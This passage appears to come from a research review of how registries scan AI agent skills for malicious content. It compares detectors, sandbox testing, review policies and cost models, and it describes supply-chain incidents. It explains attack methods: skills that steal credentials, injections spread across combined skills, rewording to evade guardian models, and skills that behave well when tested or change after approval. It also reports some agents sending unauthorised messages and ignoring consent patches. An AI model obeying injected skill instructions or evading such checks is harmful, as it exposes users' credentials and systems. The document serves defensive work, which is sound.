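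On 78 of the reviewed skills, Locate-and-Judge caught 95.4% of the malicious ones, compared with 20.0% for skillspector and 15.4% for Cisco's scanner. The comparison favours Locate-and-Judge, because the reviewed skills had already been flagged either by it or by the same larger model reading the full text. Locate-and-Judge also wrongly flagged seven of the 13 benign skills in that sample.

*MalSkills* describes a detector that reads scripts and configuration files as well as SKILL.md. It uses rules and a model to find sensitive operations, then traces how data moves between them, for example from a credential file to an upload in another script. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 popular benign skills from ClawHub, it caught 92% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner caught 96% and wrongly flagged 23%, close to its results in Yang and colleagues'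 study.

The model's final assessment accounted for most of the reduction in false positives. Without it, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 49%. The attacks that MalSkills missed included instructions that sent users to outside downloads, a weakness it shares with simpler scanners.

### Synthetic attacks and real skills

Five of the seven datasets in Yang and colleagues' study are synthetic, and they supply 643 of the 886 malicious skills and 538 of the 591 benign ones. The overall results therefore mostly describe performance on synthetic data. The attacks in these datasets follow patterns that the datasets' creators chose in advance, and differ clearly from the benign skills. Real malicious skills come from many authors and share more behaviour with legitimate ones.

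Some scanners catch a much smaller share of real attacks than of synthetic ones. With DeepSeek-V4, AI-Infra-Guard caught at least 82% of the attacks in every synthetic dataset but only 9.5% of the real attacks in MalWild. Skill-scanner with GPT-5.4 caught at least 81% in every synthetic dataset and 38.9% in MalWild. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 caught about the same share of real and synthetic attacks.

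False positives were more common on real skills, even for the better scanners. The recall and F1 scores for each dataset imply that skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 wrongly blocked about 9 of the 53 benign skills (17%) in the two real sets, compared with about 5% in the synthetic sets. For skill-scanner with the same model, the figures are about 42% and 15%. These 53 skills are harder to classify than average because other researchers had once labelled all of them malicious. Ordinary harmless skills from a registry would probably cause fewer false positives.

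Random test splits can also make a detector look better than it is, whether the attacks are real or synthetic. If skills from one collection appear in both training and testing, the detector can learn the collection's writing style. *MaliciousSkillBench* measured this with a simple word-frequency classifier. The classifier's false positive rate was 9.4% on a random split and 62.4% on new sources, while it still caught 95.6% of the attacks.

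Testing only on real attacks can also mislead, because one campaign can dominate the sample. Two accounts supplied 81% of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. VirusTotal's recall differed by 66 percentage points between parts of their benchmark, and the scanner moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when they counted only the real skills. The strongest detector built for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks that relied on malicious code, but its recall dropped sharply on prompt injection, which was almost absent from the real sample.

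Attackers can also adapt their skills to get past known scanners, so recall in practice may be lower than in these tests.

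## When should an instruction be removed automatically, and when flagged for a person?

When a scanner warns about a skill, a registry, an employer or a user has at least six options, which differ in how much damage they do if the warning is wrong.

| Action | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise | The instruction stays in the file, but the program won't run it | Any other attack in the skill still works |
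| Delete the line | Someone edits the instruction out of the file | The skill may break, and that copy no longer contains the evidence |
| Restore an earlier version | Users go back to the skill as it was before a suspicious change | This requires a clean version, and discards later improvements |
| Reject | The registry refuses or removes the whole skill | An honest author loses the skill's users |
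| Hold | Nobody can install or run the skill until a person has decided | Users of an honest skill have to wait |
| Warn | The user sees the warning and decides | Many users can't judge it, and an automated job has nobody to read it |

### Deleting a single line

Deleting one bad line from a hostile skill often leaves other attacks in place. The malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found averaged about four vulnerabilities each. Some attacks also spread outside the skill's folder, as the devinism installer did, and editing the skill afterwards would not undo that. Even if an edit removes every attack, the attacker still controls the skill and can put the payload back in the next update.

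Anyone who removes a command that uploads credentials should first save an unaltered copy as evidence. The command shows which credentials the user has to revoke and which server to look for in network logs. A registry can also search its other skills for that server's address.

Removing a command from a legitimate skill is dangerous if nobody notices the deletion, as could happen with the missing diff in summarize-changes. Replacing the command with a visible notice is safer than deleting it without one.

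Sometimes no single line is at fault because the risk comes from combining skills. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes two harmless skills by different authors, one that searches old Claude Code conversations and one that posts messages to Slack. An agent with both could find an attacker's instruction in an old conversation and obey it by sending a message. In tests of such an attack, GPT-5.2-Codex sent an unauthorised message in 2 of 12 runs and Z.ai's GLM-5 in 7 of 12. Deleting the search or posting command would have made the skill that contained it useless. The researchers instead replaced the Slack skill with one whose sending tool has its own approval setting, so the user could confirm each message without approving every shell command.

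### Rules in use

When the `disableSkillShellExecution` setting is on, Claude Code replaces each dynamic context command with the text "[shell command execution disabled by policy]", without checking whether the command is harmful. The setting therefore blocks a harmless `git diff HEAD` as well as a command that steals passwords.

The setting applies to skills from the user, projects, plugins and added directories, but not to those bundled with Claude Code or deployed through an organisation's managed settings. Because the rule depends on a skill's source and not on its content, no scanner has to guess anyone's intent. Anthropic says the setting is most useful in managed settings, where users can't override it. An organisation that turns it on accepts that some legitimate skills will lose their live data.

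The protection covers only one way a skill can get code to run. It would have stopped Datadog's rewritten version of Clawsights but not the original, in which the model ran the commands itself.

Claude Code can also put a local hold on a single skill without changing its files, which leaves the evidence intact. If a user sets the skill to "off" in `skillOverrides`, it disappears from Claude's list and the user's menu, and anyone who calls it by name gets an error. This setting doesn't apply to skills from plugins, which users manage separately.

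**ClawHub** approves, warns or blocks. OpenClaw's *API and trust*, a May 2026 documentation page, lists the main outcomes as clean, suspicious and malicious, with "pending" for unfinished checks. ClawHub can also hold, quarantine, revoke or hide a release. The page advises users not to install a held or blocked release until its owner resolves the problem or moderators restore it. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* instead labels audits Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. The policy seems to have changed little by October, when *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) reported that ClawHub labels clean skills, highlights suspicious ones and rejects malicious ones.

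ClawHub's own audit system, ClawScan, produces the verdict, using other scanners' results as evidence. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a static rule match does not by itself block installation, and ClawScan does not treat a "scary-looking capability as automatically malicious". So although Skillspector advised against installing almost half of ClawHub's skills, ClawHub did not necessarily block them.

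An unofficial guide, *clawhub skills safety*, describes a simpler policy based on VirusTotal's AI analysis. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones, and rescanned every active skill daily. This was probably an earlier policy, because in July 2026 OpenClaw described VirusTotal's results as telemetry that does not replace ClawHub's own analysis.

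A flag can warn users about a skill while leaving its instructions intact. In February 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a guide to securing an OpenClaw installation "suspicious". The automated review found the guide consistent with its stated purpose, but the registry entry didn't match the package's own metadata, and the guide recommended outside installation scripts and system-level changes. ClawScan advised users to verify the guide's origin before running anything. Deleting the installation commands would have removed part of a guide that may well have been legitimate.

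If ClawHub blocks a version as malicious, the publisher can download the stored scan results and fix the listing. OpenClaw also has an appeal form for people locked out of their accounts by a ban. The scan results help a publisher who has something to fix, but one whose skill was harmless needs a person to reconsider the verdict.

skills.sh puts a "Contains Shell Commands" notice on skills that contain Claude Code's placeholder for dynamic context commands, and asks users to review those skills carefully. The notice appears on the site's *Command Development* page, which is for an Anthropic skill that teaches people how to write such commands. Asking for a review is reasonable here because someone still has to check whether any of the examples would run. Deleting every match would remove the examples from the lesson.

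The site also displays security audits by three outside companies. In *SkillSecurer*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) examined 954 popular skills with complete audits and found that at least one company had flagged 378 of them, or 40%. The security company Snyk had flagged 326. For 169 of those, its only warning was that the skill read content from third parties, which many useful skills have to do. Without that rule and another about unverifiable outside dependencies, Snyk's count would fall to 61. Reviewers can use these audits to decide where to look, but automatically removing every skill that any company flagged would take down two in five of the popular skills examined.

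Other registries do less. Yang and colleagues list no scanner for skillsmp.com and skills.rest, where Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills. Users who install from those sites have to check the skills themselves.

### Tests of automatic removal

*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested a "guardian", a language model that reads a skill before the agent does and removes anything it classifies as an injected instruction. A static guardian rewrites all the files before the session begins. A dynamic guardian leaves the files unchanged and filters the text each time the agent requests it.

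The researchers combined 48 injections from SKILL-INJECT with ordinary tasks to make 139 test cases. They measured task success on 100 of these. The guardian always used the same model as the agent it protected.

| Agent's model | Guardian | Attacks attempted by the agent | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dynamic | 12.9% | 82.8% |
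| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Static | 7.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 52.5% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Dynamic | 2.9% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Static | 5.0% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | None | 12.2% | 72.0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Dynamic | 2.9% | 66.0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Static | 2.9% | 67.0% |

Both guardians stopped most of the attacks and did better than a warning in the agent's standing instructions. Sonnet still attempted 23.0% of the attacks even when the warning named the exact attack. The effect on task success was mixed, although the researchers conclude that guardians largely preserve it. Sonnet completed more tasks with a guardian, while the other two models completed four to seven percentage points fewer. With about 100 tasks per setting, some of these differences could be chance.

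The static guardian also made changes that the task scores may not reflect. It deleted all 150 of the skills' extra Markdown files and moved their content into SKILL.md, and the PowerPoint skill lost about half its content in the process. A test that used only the remaining half would not detect this loss, though it would affect any user who needed the rest. Every test case contained an injection, so the experiment can't show how much a guardian would remove from clean skills, which make up most of a registry.

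The guardian also had no information about the user's task, which might have shown whether an instruction to back up files was legitimate. Rewording the injections helped some of them get through. On 43 cases that the researchers chose for their vulnerability to rewording, counting every version of each attack raised the success rate from 9.3% to 39.5% against the static guardian and from 9.3% to 18.6% against the dynamic guardian.

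A tool that removes only the harmful instruction has to find it. Mecca and colleagues checked whether scanners located the injected text or only flagged the skill containing it. On 165 skills from SKILL-INJECT, Cisco's scanner with Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every skill but identified the injection in only about 79%. A program that deleted whatever the scanner identified would have left the attack in place in about a fifth of the skills, and might have deleted something harmless. Another model estimated these location figures, and human reviewers agreed with its classification in 52 of 64 cases across all the scanners.

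The researchers' own system, SkillSecurer, located all 165 injections. It also writes a patch for each problem it finds and is instructed to change as little as possible. When they ran it on the 954 popular skills from skills.sh, it mainly found weaknesses in legitimate ones. Reviewers confirmed 84 of 100 sampled findings. Of those 84, 75 had a complete patch, and the reviewers judged 65 of the patches effective. The other ten left part of the risk in place, relied on instructions that nothing enforces, or restricted the skill too much.

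Mecca and colleagues then attacked five of the skills with six different models. The attacks succeeded in 13 of 30 runs before patching and in 3 of 30 afterwards. In those three runs, the patch had added a warning. One patch told the agent to explain a risk and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored it and ran the script. Another banned forwarding a login code, but the ban was in the skill's troubleshooting section, and two models went straight to the script without reaching that section. Changing the command is more reliable than adding advice about it. The researchers did not test whether the patched skills still did their original jobs.

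Gandhi and colleagues did run that test, although their system only recommends changes and leaves the decision to the user. They scanned 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories and found 55 weaknesses, including two that arose from pairs of skills. None of the skills with confirmed individual weaknesses was malicious. For 37 of the 55, the system recommended rewriting the skill's instructions, and 20 of those also needed a change to the user's settings. For most of the others, it recommended replacing the skill with a safer one.

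For 47 weaknesses, the remedy blocked the attack in all three trials and the skill still completed its tested task. Six remedies worked only partly, and the researchers could not evaluate the other two. The researchers acted as the user and withheld approval for the harmful step, so the result assumes that real users would also withhold it. They count a patch as partial if it only tells the agent to ask for confirmation, because injected text could persuade the agent not to ask.

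Automatic repair is also imperfect when there is no attacker. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) reports an experiment on 200 skills with quality defects, such as vague descriptions. A language model given a list of the defects fixed 58.4% of them and introduced about 12 new ones in total. The paper recommends a mandatory safety check after any repair.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) proposes confining a skill instead of editing it, using a sandbox that allows only the access the skill declares. Honest skills with accurate declarations would keep working, and hostile ones would be limited in what they could reach. But Pandey and colleagues found that many honest authors declare too little, so their skills would fail. A sandbox also can't easily distinguish theft from an ordinary upload if the skill needs broad network access.

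### How many honest skills would automatic blocking remove?

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, about the share Liu and colleagues reported. The registry runs skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which had the best balance of recall (93.0%) and false positive rate (6.3%) in Yang and colleagues' test.

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 149 | 6,290 | 6,439 |
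| Passed | 11 | 93,550 | 93,561 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Only 2.3% of the skills the scanner blocks are malicious, or one for every 42 legitimate skills. The scanner's error rates look good, but the registry has so many legitimate skills that even the small share blocked by mistake outnumbers the attacks. If 12% of the skills in the registry were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc, about 67% of the skills the same scanner blocked would be malicious.

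A rule with no known false positives isn't necessarily safe either. ClawHub's static engine blocked none of the 591 benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which here is about 0.5%. On the imaginary registry, the engine could therefore block up to about 500 honest skills. Its recall was 7.4%, so it would catch only 12 malicious ones.

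For 90% of its blocks to be correct, the engine could wrongly block only about one of the 99,840 honest skills. Showing this with the same kind of test would take roughly 230,000 honest skills with no false blocks. Checking the skills that the rule blocks is much easier. If people review 30 of them and all 30 are malicious, the same rule of thumb suggests that at least 90% of the rule's blocks are correct. The 30 need to be a random sample, and copies from one campaign would provide little evidence about other attacks.

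Several of these inputs are uncertain:

- Yang and colleagues later confirmed only 95 of Liu's 157 skills as malicious. At that rate, the registry would have about 97 malicious skills and only 1.4% of the scanner's blocks would be correct. On the other hand, Liu's study probably missed some attacks.
- Most of the benign skills in the test were synthetic, and the false positive rate could be much higher on unfamiliar skills, as it was for SkillScreen.
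- A real registry also has many risky or suspicious skills, which the test left out, and the scanner would presumably block some of them.

A second scanner could reduce false blocks by confirming the first one's findings, but the pair would miss every attack that the second scanner missed. Huang and colleagues note that filtering their own detector's results through a more precise model would limit recall to about 43% on skills from unfamiliar sources. Two agreeing scanners might justify stronger action against the skills they both flag, but a skill that only one of them flags may still be malicious.

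### The cheapest decision

The right action depends on the probability *p* that the skill is malicious, given all the evidence, and on the loss from each mistake. Let *M* be the loss from leaving an attack in place, *B* the loss from removing a good skill, and *c* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the review is always right and that holding the skill during review prevents any harm.

| Decision | Expected cost |
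|---|---|
| Leave the skill in place | *p* × *M* |
| Remove it automatically | (1 − *p*) × *B* |
| Hold it and review it | *c* |

Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the skill in place when *p* is above *c*/*M*, because *c* is then smaller than *pM*. It has a lower expected loss than automatic removal when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*B*, because *c* is then smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*. Review is therefore the best of the three choices when *p* is between those two limits.

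Suppose a missed attack does 1,000 units of harm, the loss of a good skill does 50 and a review takes effort equivalent to 5. The lower limit is then 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the upper limit is 1 − 5/50, or 90%. The registry should accept skills with less than a 0.5% chance of being malicious, automatically remove those above 90% and have a person review the rest.

On the imaginary registry, a blocked skill has a 2.3% chance of being malicious, so it should go to a reviewer. The total loss would be about 32,000 units if all 6,439 blocked skills were reviewed, 149,000 if they were all left in place, and 314,500 if they were all removed. A skill that passes the scanner has about a 0.01% chance of being malicious, well below the lower limit for review. Even during ClawHavoc, a block from this scanner alone would have justified a review, not automatic removal.

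Without a reviewer, the only options are to leave the instruction or remove it. Removal then does less expected harm when *p* is above *B*/(*M* + *B*), or 4.8% with the same values of *M* and *B*. A registry without reviewers should therefore remove skills on much weaker evidence, and it will remove more skills written by honest authors.

The limits also change when the assumptions do:

- **Fallible reviewers.** If reviewers miss one attack in ten but never reject a good skill, the upper limit falls from 90% to 30%, because each missed attack is so expensive. Automatic removal would then have been cheaper for the skills blocked during ClawHavoc.
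- **Delays.** If a hold costs the users of an honest skill 10 units, review is cheapest between about 1.5% and 87.5%. A long queue would narrow the range further.
- **Reversible removal.** If quick appeals cut the loss from a wrong removal from 50 to 20, the upper limit falls to 75%. Good appeals therefore justify more automation.
- **Higher stakes.** If a successful attack would cost 10,000 units, perhaps because the agent has access to a company's servers, review becomes worthwhile at 0.05%.

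Neutralising one command usually hurts an honest author less than rejecting the whole skill, but if the skill is hostile, the rest of it can still do harm. It works best when the organisation objects to a type of command, as with Claude Code's setting, or when a reviewer has already established that the rest of the skill is safe.

The calculation also covers only malice. An exploitable skill can have a *p* close to zero and still let a stranger take over the user's machine. For such skills, the decision depends on how easily outside input can reach the command and how much damage it could do.

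### Criteria for each action

The table below combines these results with the tests for distinguishing an attack from legitimate automation. "Practice" marks something that a product, registry or research team already does. "Inference" marks a conclusion from the evidence and the cost calculation, which nobody has tested as a complete policy. If a skill fits more than one row, the most restrictive action should apply until a person reviews it.

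| What the evidence shows | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is an exact copy of one that people have confirmed as malicious | Automatic removal: reject the whole skill and save a copy as evidence | Practice: ClawHub blocks skills it judges malicious. Inference: requiring an exact match |
| An organisation doesn't allow dynamic context commands from this source | Automatic removal: neutralise the commands and leave a visible notice | Practice: Claude Code's `disableSkillShellExecution` |
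| Someone has added a suspicious instruction to a previously honest skill | Hold and review the new version, and restore the earlier one in the meantime | Inference |
| The skill sends a credential to a service that didn't issue it, or tells the agent to hide an action from the user | Hold and review | Practice: ClawHub can hold releases. Inference: using these two signs as triggers |
| A scanner blocks the skill, but nobody has confirmed the finding | Hold and review | Practice: ClawHub warns about suspicious skills. Inference: holding them as well |
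| The purpose is legitimate, but outside input can reach a command or the permissions are too broad | Repair by the author, with a hold until then if the possible damage is serious | Practice: Gandhi and colleagues and Mecca and colleagues reported weaknesses to authors. Inference: the hold |
| The command fits the skill's purpose, a reviewer can read all the code, and any data goes where the user expects | Accept | Practice: ClawHub doesn't treat a powerful capability as malicious in itself. Inference: the combination of conditions |

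## How can a flagged skill be checked, and how long does approval hold?

Holding flagged skills makes sense only if somebody can get through the queue. In the ClawHub audit reports that Yang and colleagues collected, about 38,700 skills had a skillspector recommendation against installation. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 6,450 hours, more than three years for one full-time reviewer, and authors would keep publishing new versions in the meantime. By comparison, Snyk had people review hundreds of skills to check its automated scanning.

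Grouping identical copies would leave fewer flagged skills to review. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 real malicious skills, only 193 were left, so one decision could have settled several flags. Near-copies are harder to group. Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills contained no exact duplicates, although one publisher had made 85 of them from a single template.

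It is unclear how often reviewers decide correctly. Both of these teams had people judge skills, but neither planted known attacks to see how many the reviewers would catch. There was disagreement over almost a third of the "malicious" labels that Yang and colleagues rechecked, which suggests that even careful reviewers often reach different conclusions.

Neither study measured how often users approve warnings out of habit. Gandhi and colleagues tested permission prompts as a remedy but assumed that the user would refuse the harmful step. Warnings are so common that there is reason to doubt this assumption. Skillspector reported at least one finding of low severity or higher for 91.4% of ClawHub skills, so a user learns almost nothing from a warning.

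### What a reviewer needs to see

A verdict without a reason is of little use to a reviewer. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes running skillspector's rules on the skills the author's company uses. Almost all of the 15 flagged skills were official plugins, including skills that teach an agent to write commands and hooks, and in one case the scanner had mistaken a safeguard for an attack. This was a small test at one company, but it shows why the reason matters. A reviewer who can see the rule and the line that matched it can quickly dismiss such a finding. The reviewer should get the findings from the scan that raised the flag, because a repeat scan may give a different verdict.

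The reviewer also needs the raw file, since a rendered web page doesn't always show everything the model reads. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) follows an analysis of 35,878 skills and reports that some malicious ones hide instructions from reviewers. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* reports that a scan of ClawHub and OpenAI's skill collection found invisible characters in both. Most were ordinary parts of emoji, and a few were in test cases for security scanners. A good review tool would mark such characters and show whether they encode any text.

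The reviewer needs every file bundled with the skill, not just SKILL.md, and a list of the files the scanner skipped. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed nine scanners and found that all of them skip part of a skill, such as certain folders or file types.

ClawHub publishes version histories and file hashes, so it is easy to compare a skill with its earlier version, but this helps only if the earlier version was clean. Ox Security found that 82% of one group of components were malicious in the first version it observed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. That figure appears to describe MCP servers (programs that give agents extra tools) rather than skills, but the ClawHavoc skills were also malicious from the start.

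Finally, the reviewer needs to know what data the skill reads and where it sends that data. Of the skills that Ox Security flagged, 44% told the agent to send data out. VirusTotal (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash model to summarise what a skill does, regardless of what its description claims, including whether it runs outside code, reads sensitive data or uses the network. This summary saves time, but someone still has to check who owns each address, because few reviewers know every product's real address from memory. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, shows that a wrong web address can be the only flaw in a skill's installation instructions.

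### Running the skill in a sandbox

Reading a skill can't settle what it does if its author has disguised the code. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate, a program that runs a suspicious skill in an isolated container and tracks what happens to the user's data. It could be used to test a weather skill like rankaj, which gave a real forecast while sending the user's API keys to an attacker.

1. SkillDetonate starts an agent inside the container and has it carry out the skill.
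2. When the skill opens the file of keys, SkillDetonate supplies a unique label in place of the contents. The test never uses a real key.
3. SkillDetonate follows the label. If a program reads the labelled file and then writes another file, the new file counts as sensitive too, even if the program encrypted the data. The agent's model sees only the label, so if it later repeats the label, the data must have come from that file.
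4. If the skill writes new instructions while it runs, SkillDetonate gives them to the same agent, so the test covers them as well.
5. The skill sends the labelled data to a server that isn't on a list of trusted addresses, and SkillDetonate reports a violation. The correct forecast makes no difference.

Under a separate rule for changes to the machine, SkillDetonate reports a violation if the skill writes outside permitted folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

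Both rules depend on lists that someone has to write. The ClawCall skill, which sends its own API key to its own service, could break the first rule unless that service is on the trusted list, and SDKMAN's official installer could break the second. SkillDetonate can show where data went, but a person still has to decide whether it should have been sent there.

The researchers tested SkillDetonate on synthetic attacks, real malicious skills and benign skills. They also made two disguised versions of each skill that did the same thing as the original, and ran Cisco's scanner for comparison. The table gives the share of skills that each program flagged.

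| Skills tested | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks, original | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| Synthetic attacks, disguised | 96.7% and 95.3% | 5.3% and 24% |
| Real malicious skills, original | 87.6% | 98.6% |
| Real malicious skills, disguised | 83.8% and 90.5% | 10.1% and 9.6% |
| Benign skills, original | 2% | 2% |
| Benign skills, disguised | 4% and 0% | 2% and 30% |

On average, SkillDetonate detected 97% of the synthetic attacks and 87% of the real ones, with 2% false positives. Cisco's scanner caught more of the real attacks in their original form, so a quick scan is still worth running first. The sandbox is most useful when an attacker has disguised the skill.

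The 2% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic. It comes from three false alarms on what appear to be 50 benign skills, each in three versions. Cisco's scanner also flagged only 2% of the originals, but it wrongly blocked 12–18% of the benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test, which suggests that the benign skills here were unusually easy to classify.

The 87% rate covers only the 622 of 703 real malicious skills whose attacks could run in a single Linux container. Counting the other 81 as misses would lower it to about 77%. The result is also limited because most of the original collection came from two accounts.

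Tracking where data goes mainly helps clear legitimate skills. When the researchers turned tracking off, detection of synthetic attacks hardly changed, but false positives rose from 2% to 16%, because a skill that only read a sensitive file or used the network looked the same as one that stole data.

SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill. Testing all 38,700 ClawHub skills that skillspector advised against would take one machine about 69 days, or 20 machines less than four days. A registry could therefore test all the flagged skills before a person looks at any of them.

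On the imaginary registry of 100,000 skills, the scanner blocked 149 malicious skills and 6,290 legitimate ones. If SkillDetonate's published error rates held for those skills, it would report violations in about 130 of the malicious skills and 126 of the legitimate ones. People would have about 256 skills to review instead of 6,439. About half of the 256 would be malicious, too few to justify automatic removal. A blocked skill with no reported violation would have about a 0.3% chance of being malicious, below the 0.5% at which a review was worthwhile.

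The real saving would probably be smaller, because scanners tend to flag legitimate skills that handle credentials or install software, and a sandbox is more likely to flag those too. If the sandbox wrongly flagged 20% of them, people would have about 1,400 skills to review, which would still be a large reduction.

Another sandbox, AI Total, is already open to the public. It is a free service from Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, and it runs skills among fake credentials and other bait. Zenity says it uncovered dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including one that had more than 250,000 installs and had gone undetected for several months. The announcement gives no detection or false positive rate, so AI Total is hard to compare with SkillDetonate.

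### Attacks that a test run doesn't trigger

A sandbox can observe only what the agent does. In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so the skill looked clean. Testing with a cautious model can therefore miss an attack that might succeed when a user runs the skill with a less cautious one. Datadog's researchers found that even two versions of Claude Opus treated the same malicious skill differently.

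A clean result would be more useful with a record of the instructions the agent skipped, so that a reviewer could read them closely. If the agent refused to run the skill at all, the reviewer learns almost nothing from the test about what the skill would do.

Other attacks failed in the container because they lacked something they needed, such as an API key, an online account or a working remote server. The attacker may later bring such a server back online. A few tests ran past the 15-minute limit.

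Attackers can write a skill that behaves well whenever it appears to be under test. Ji and colleagues suggest running the skill repeatedly with different requests, using more realistic containers with imitation online services, and testing with an agent trained to follow every instruction in a skill. They acknowledge that no test is guaranteed to trigger every hidden behaviour.

### When a skill changes after approval

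Approval covers only the content that someone reviewed. A skill's author can replace its files without changing its name, page or install count. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who did this in July 2026. The attacker copied the code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, along with its skills, and published the copy under a similar name. The copied skills then appeared on skills.sh.

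| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a review of the skill files would have found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | skills.sh recorded the first installs | Unchanged copies of legitimate skills |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository | The same clean files |
| 11 July | The attacker put a malicious setup document in seven places | The attack, if the reviewer opened that document |
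| 2 August | skills.sh and GitHub removed the copies after Zenity Labs reported them | – |

The setup document contained instructions to download and run a program that collected passwords, login keys and access tokens. An agent opened the document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Even after 11 July, a reviewer who read only the main skill files would have seen ordinary tasks. Several of the skills also sent the agent to another skill, which pointed to the setup document, so someone reviewing one skill by itself could miss the attack.

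By 2 August, the install counters for the copied skills totaled more than 1.7 million. This isn't a count of victims, because one person could install several skills or reinstall the same one, and some installs happened while the files were still clean. After 11 July, installing a skill generally did no harm unless an agent followed the setup instructions or ran the altered software. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many unique victims there were. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* also notes that Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject.

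The same attacker published two packages containing a similar password stealer on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. Two packages are a small sample, but the difference suggests defenders watch new packages more closely than changes to skills.

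Approval can become outdated even if the reviewed files don't change. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the security company AIR's harmless skill linked to a web page that AIR could rewrite after scanners had cleared the skill. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

### Keeping approval up to date

A registry or an agent program can tie approval to a file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub calculates a hash for every skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. Ji and colleagues describe a stricter use, in which the program records a hash of the skill's whole folder when it scans the skill, then checks the folder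 against that hash before every run.

That check would have protected someone who approved a Paperclip copy on 5 July, because the new setup document would have changed the hash on 11 July. It would not have helped anyone who first installed the skill after that date, because they would have approved the malicious version from the start. A hash of the skill folder also does not cover files elsewhere in the repository or web pages.

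Ji and colleagues say that the check also covers skills that unpack hidden files into their own folder. But the folder would still match before the first run, so the attack could succeed once. The check would also stop legitimate skills that update themselves.

Blocking known bad hashes is a much weaker measure. VirusTotal (2026) describes a tool for agents that can optionally do this, but it blocks only exact matches with files VirusTotal has already flagged. Flagging one file therefore doesn't block near-copies made from the same template, because their hashes differ. The tool also never uploads text files or scripts automatically, which protects private files but means it won't submit a new malicious SKILL.md for analysis. If VirusTotal is unavailable, the agent carries on by default.

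A fresh review after every change would protect new users as well, if the registry held each new version until someone approved it. But the review queue would grow, and urgent security fixes would have to wait in it. Reviewers can save time by reading only the changes, but a one-line change may point to an unfamiliar file or address that also needs checking. Fresh reviews also don't help if the first reviewer mistakenly approved a malicious skill, because its author can avoid another review by leaving it unchanged.

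Daily rescans need a reviewer only when they find something. OpenClaw announced them for ClawHub in February 2026, to catch skills that become malicious after publication. They could limit the delay before a new scan to about a day, but OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", and a rescan can't catch an attack the scanner doesn't recognise.

A later campaign shows how this can fail. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, attackers copied well-known skills and added a password stealer for Windows. On 26 November 2026, AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, including hundreds of copied skills. Three automated security services had passed one infected skill, which was still in a public directory.

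Daily rescans also make it more likely that an inconsistent scanner will eventually flag a legitimate skill that hasn't changed. When a rescan catches an attack, the registry can remove the skill from its site but not from users' machines. The Next Web notes that people who installed the malicious Paperclip skills had to remove them by hand.

A registry can deal with linked pages by refusing skills that take instructions from a source whose content can change. Authors would have to put the instructions in the skill's folder or pin them by linking to a fixed version that a program can check against a hash. Moltbook would have to publish each update to its self-updating skill for review. Pinning doesn't make the fixed version safe, and it delays security fixes.

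Extending the rule to software packages would affect many more honest authors, because almost every skill that declares dependencies leaves at least one unpinned. Authors also can't pin content that has to be current, such as today's pull request comments or security advisories. That text didn't exist when the skill was reviewed, so the risk of prompt injection remains. The user has to rely on the model's judgement and on whatever permission checks apply when the agent acts.
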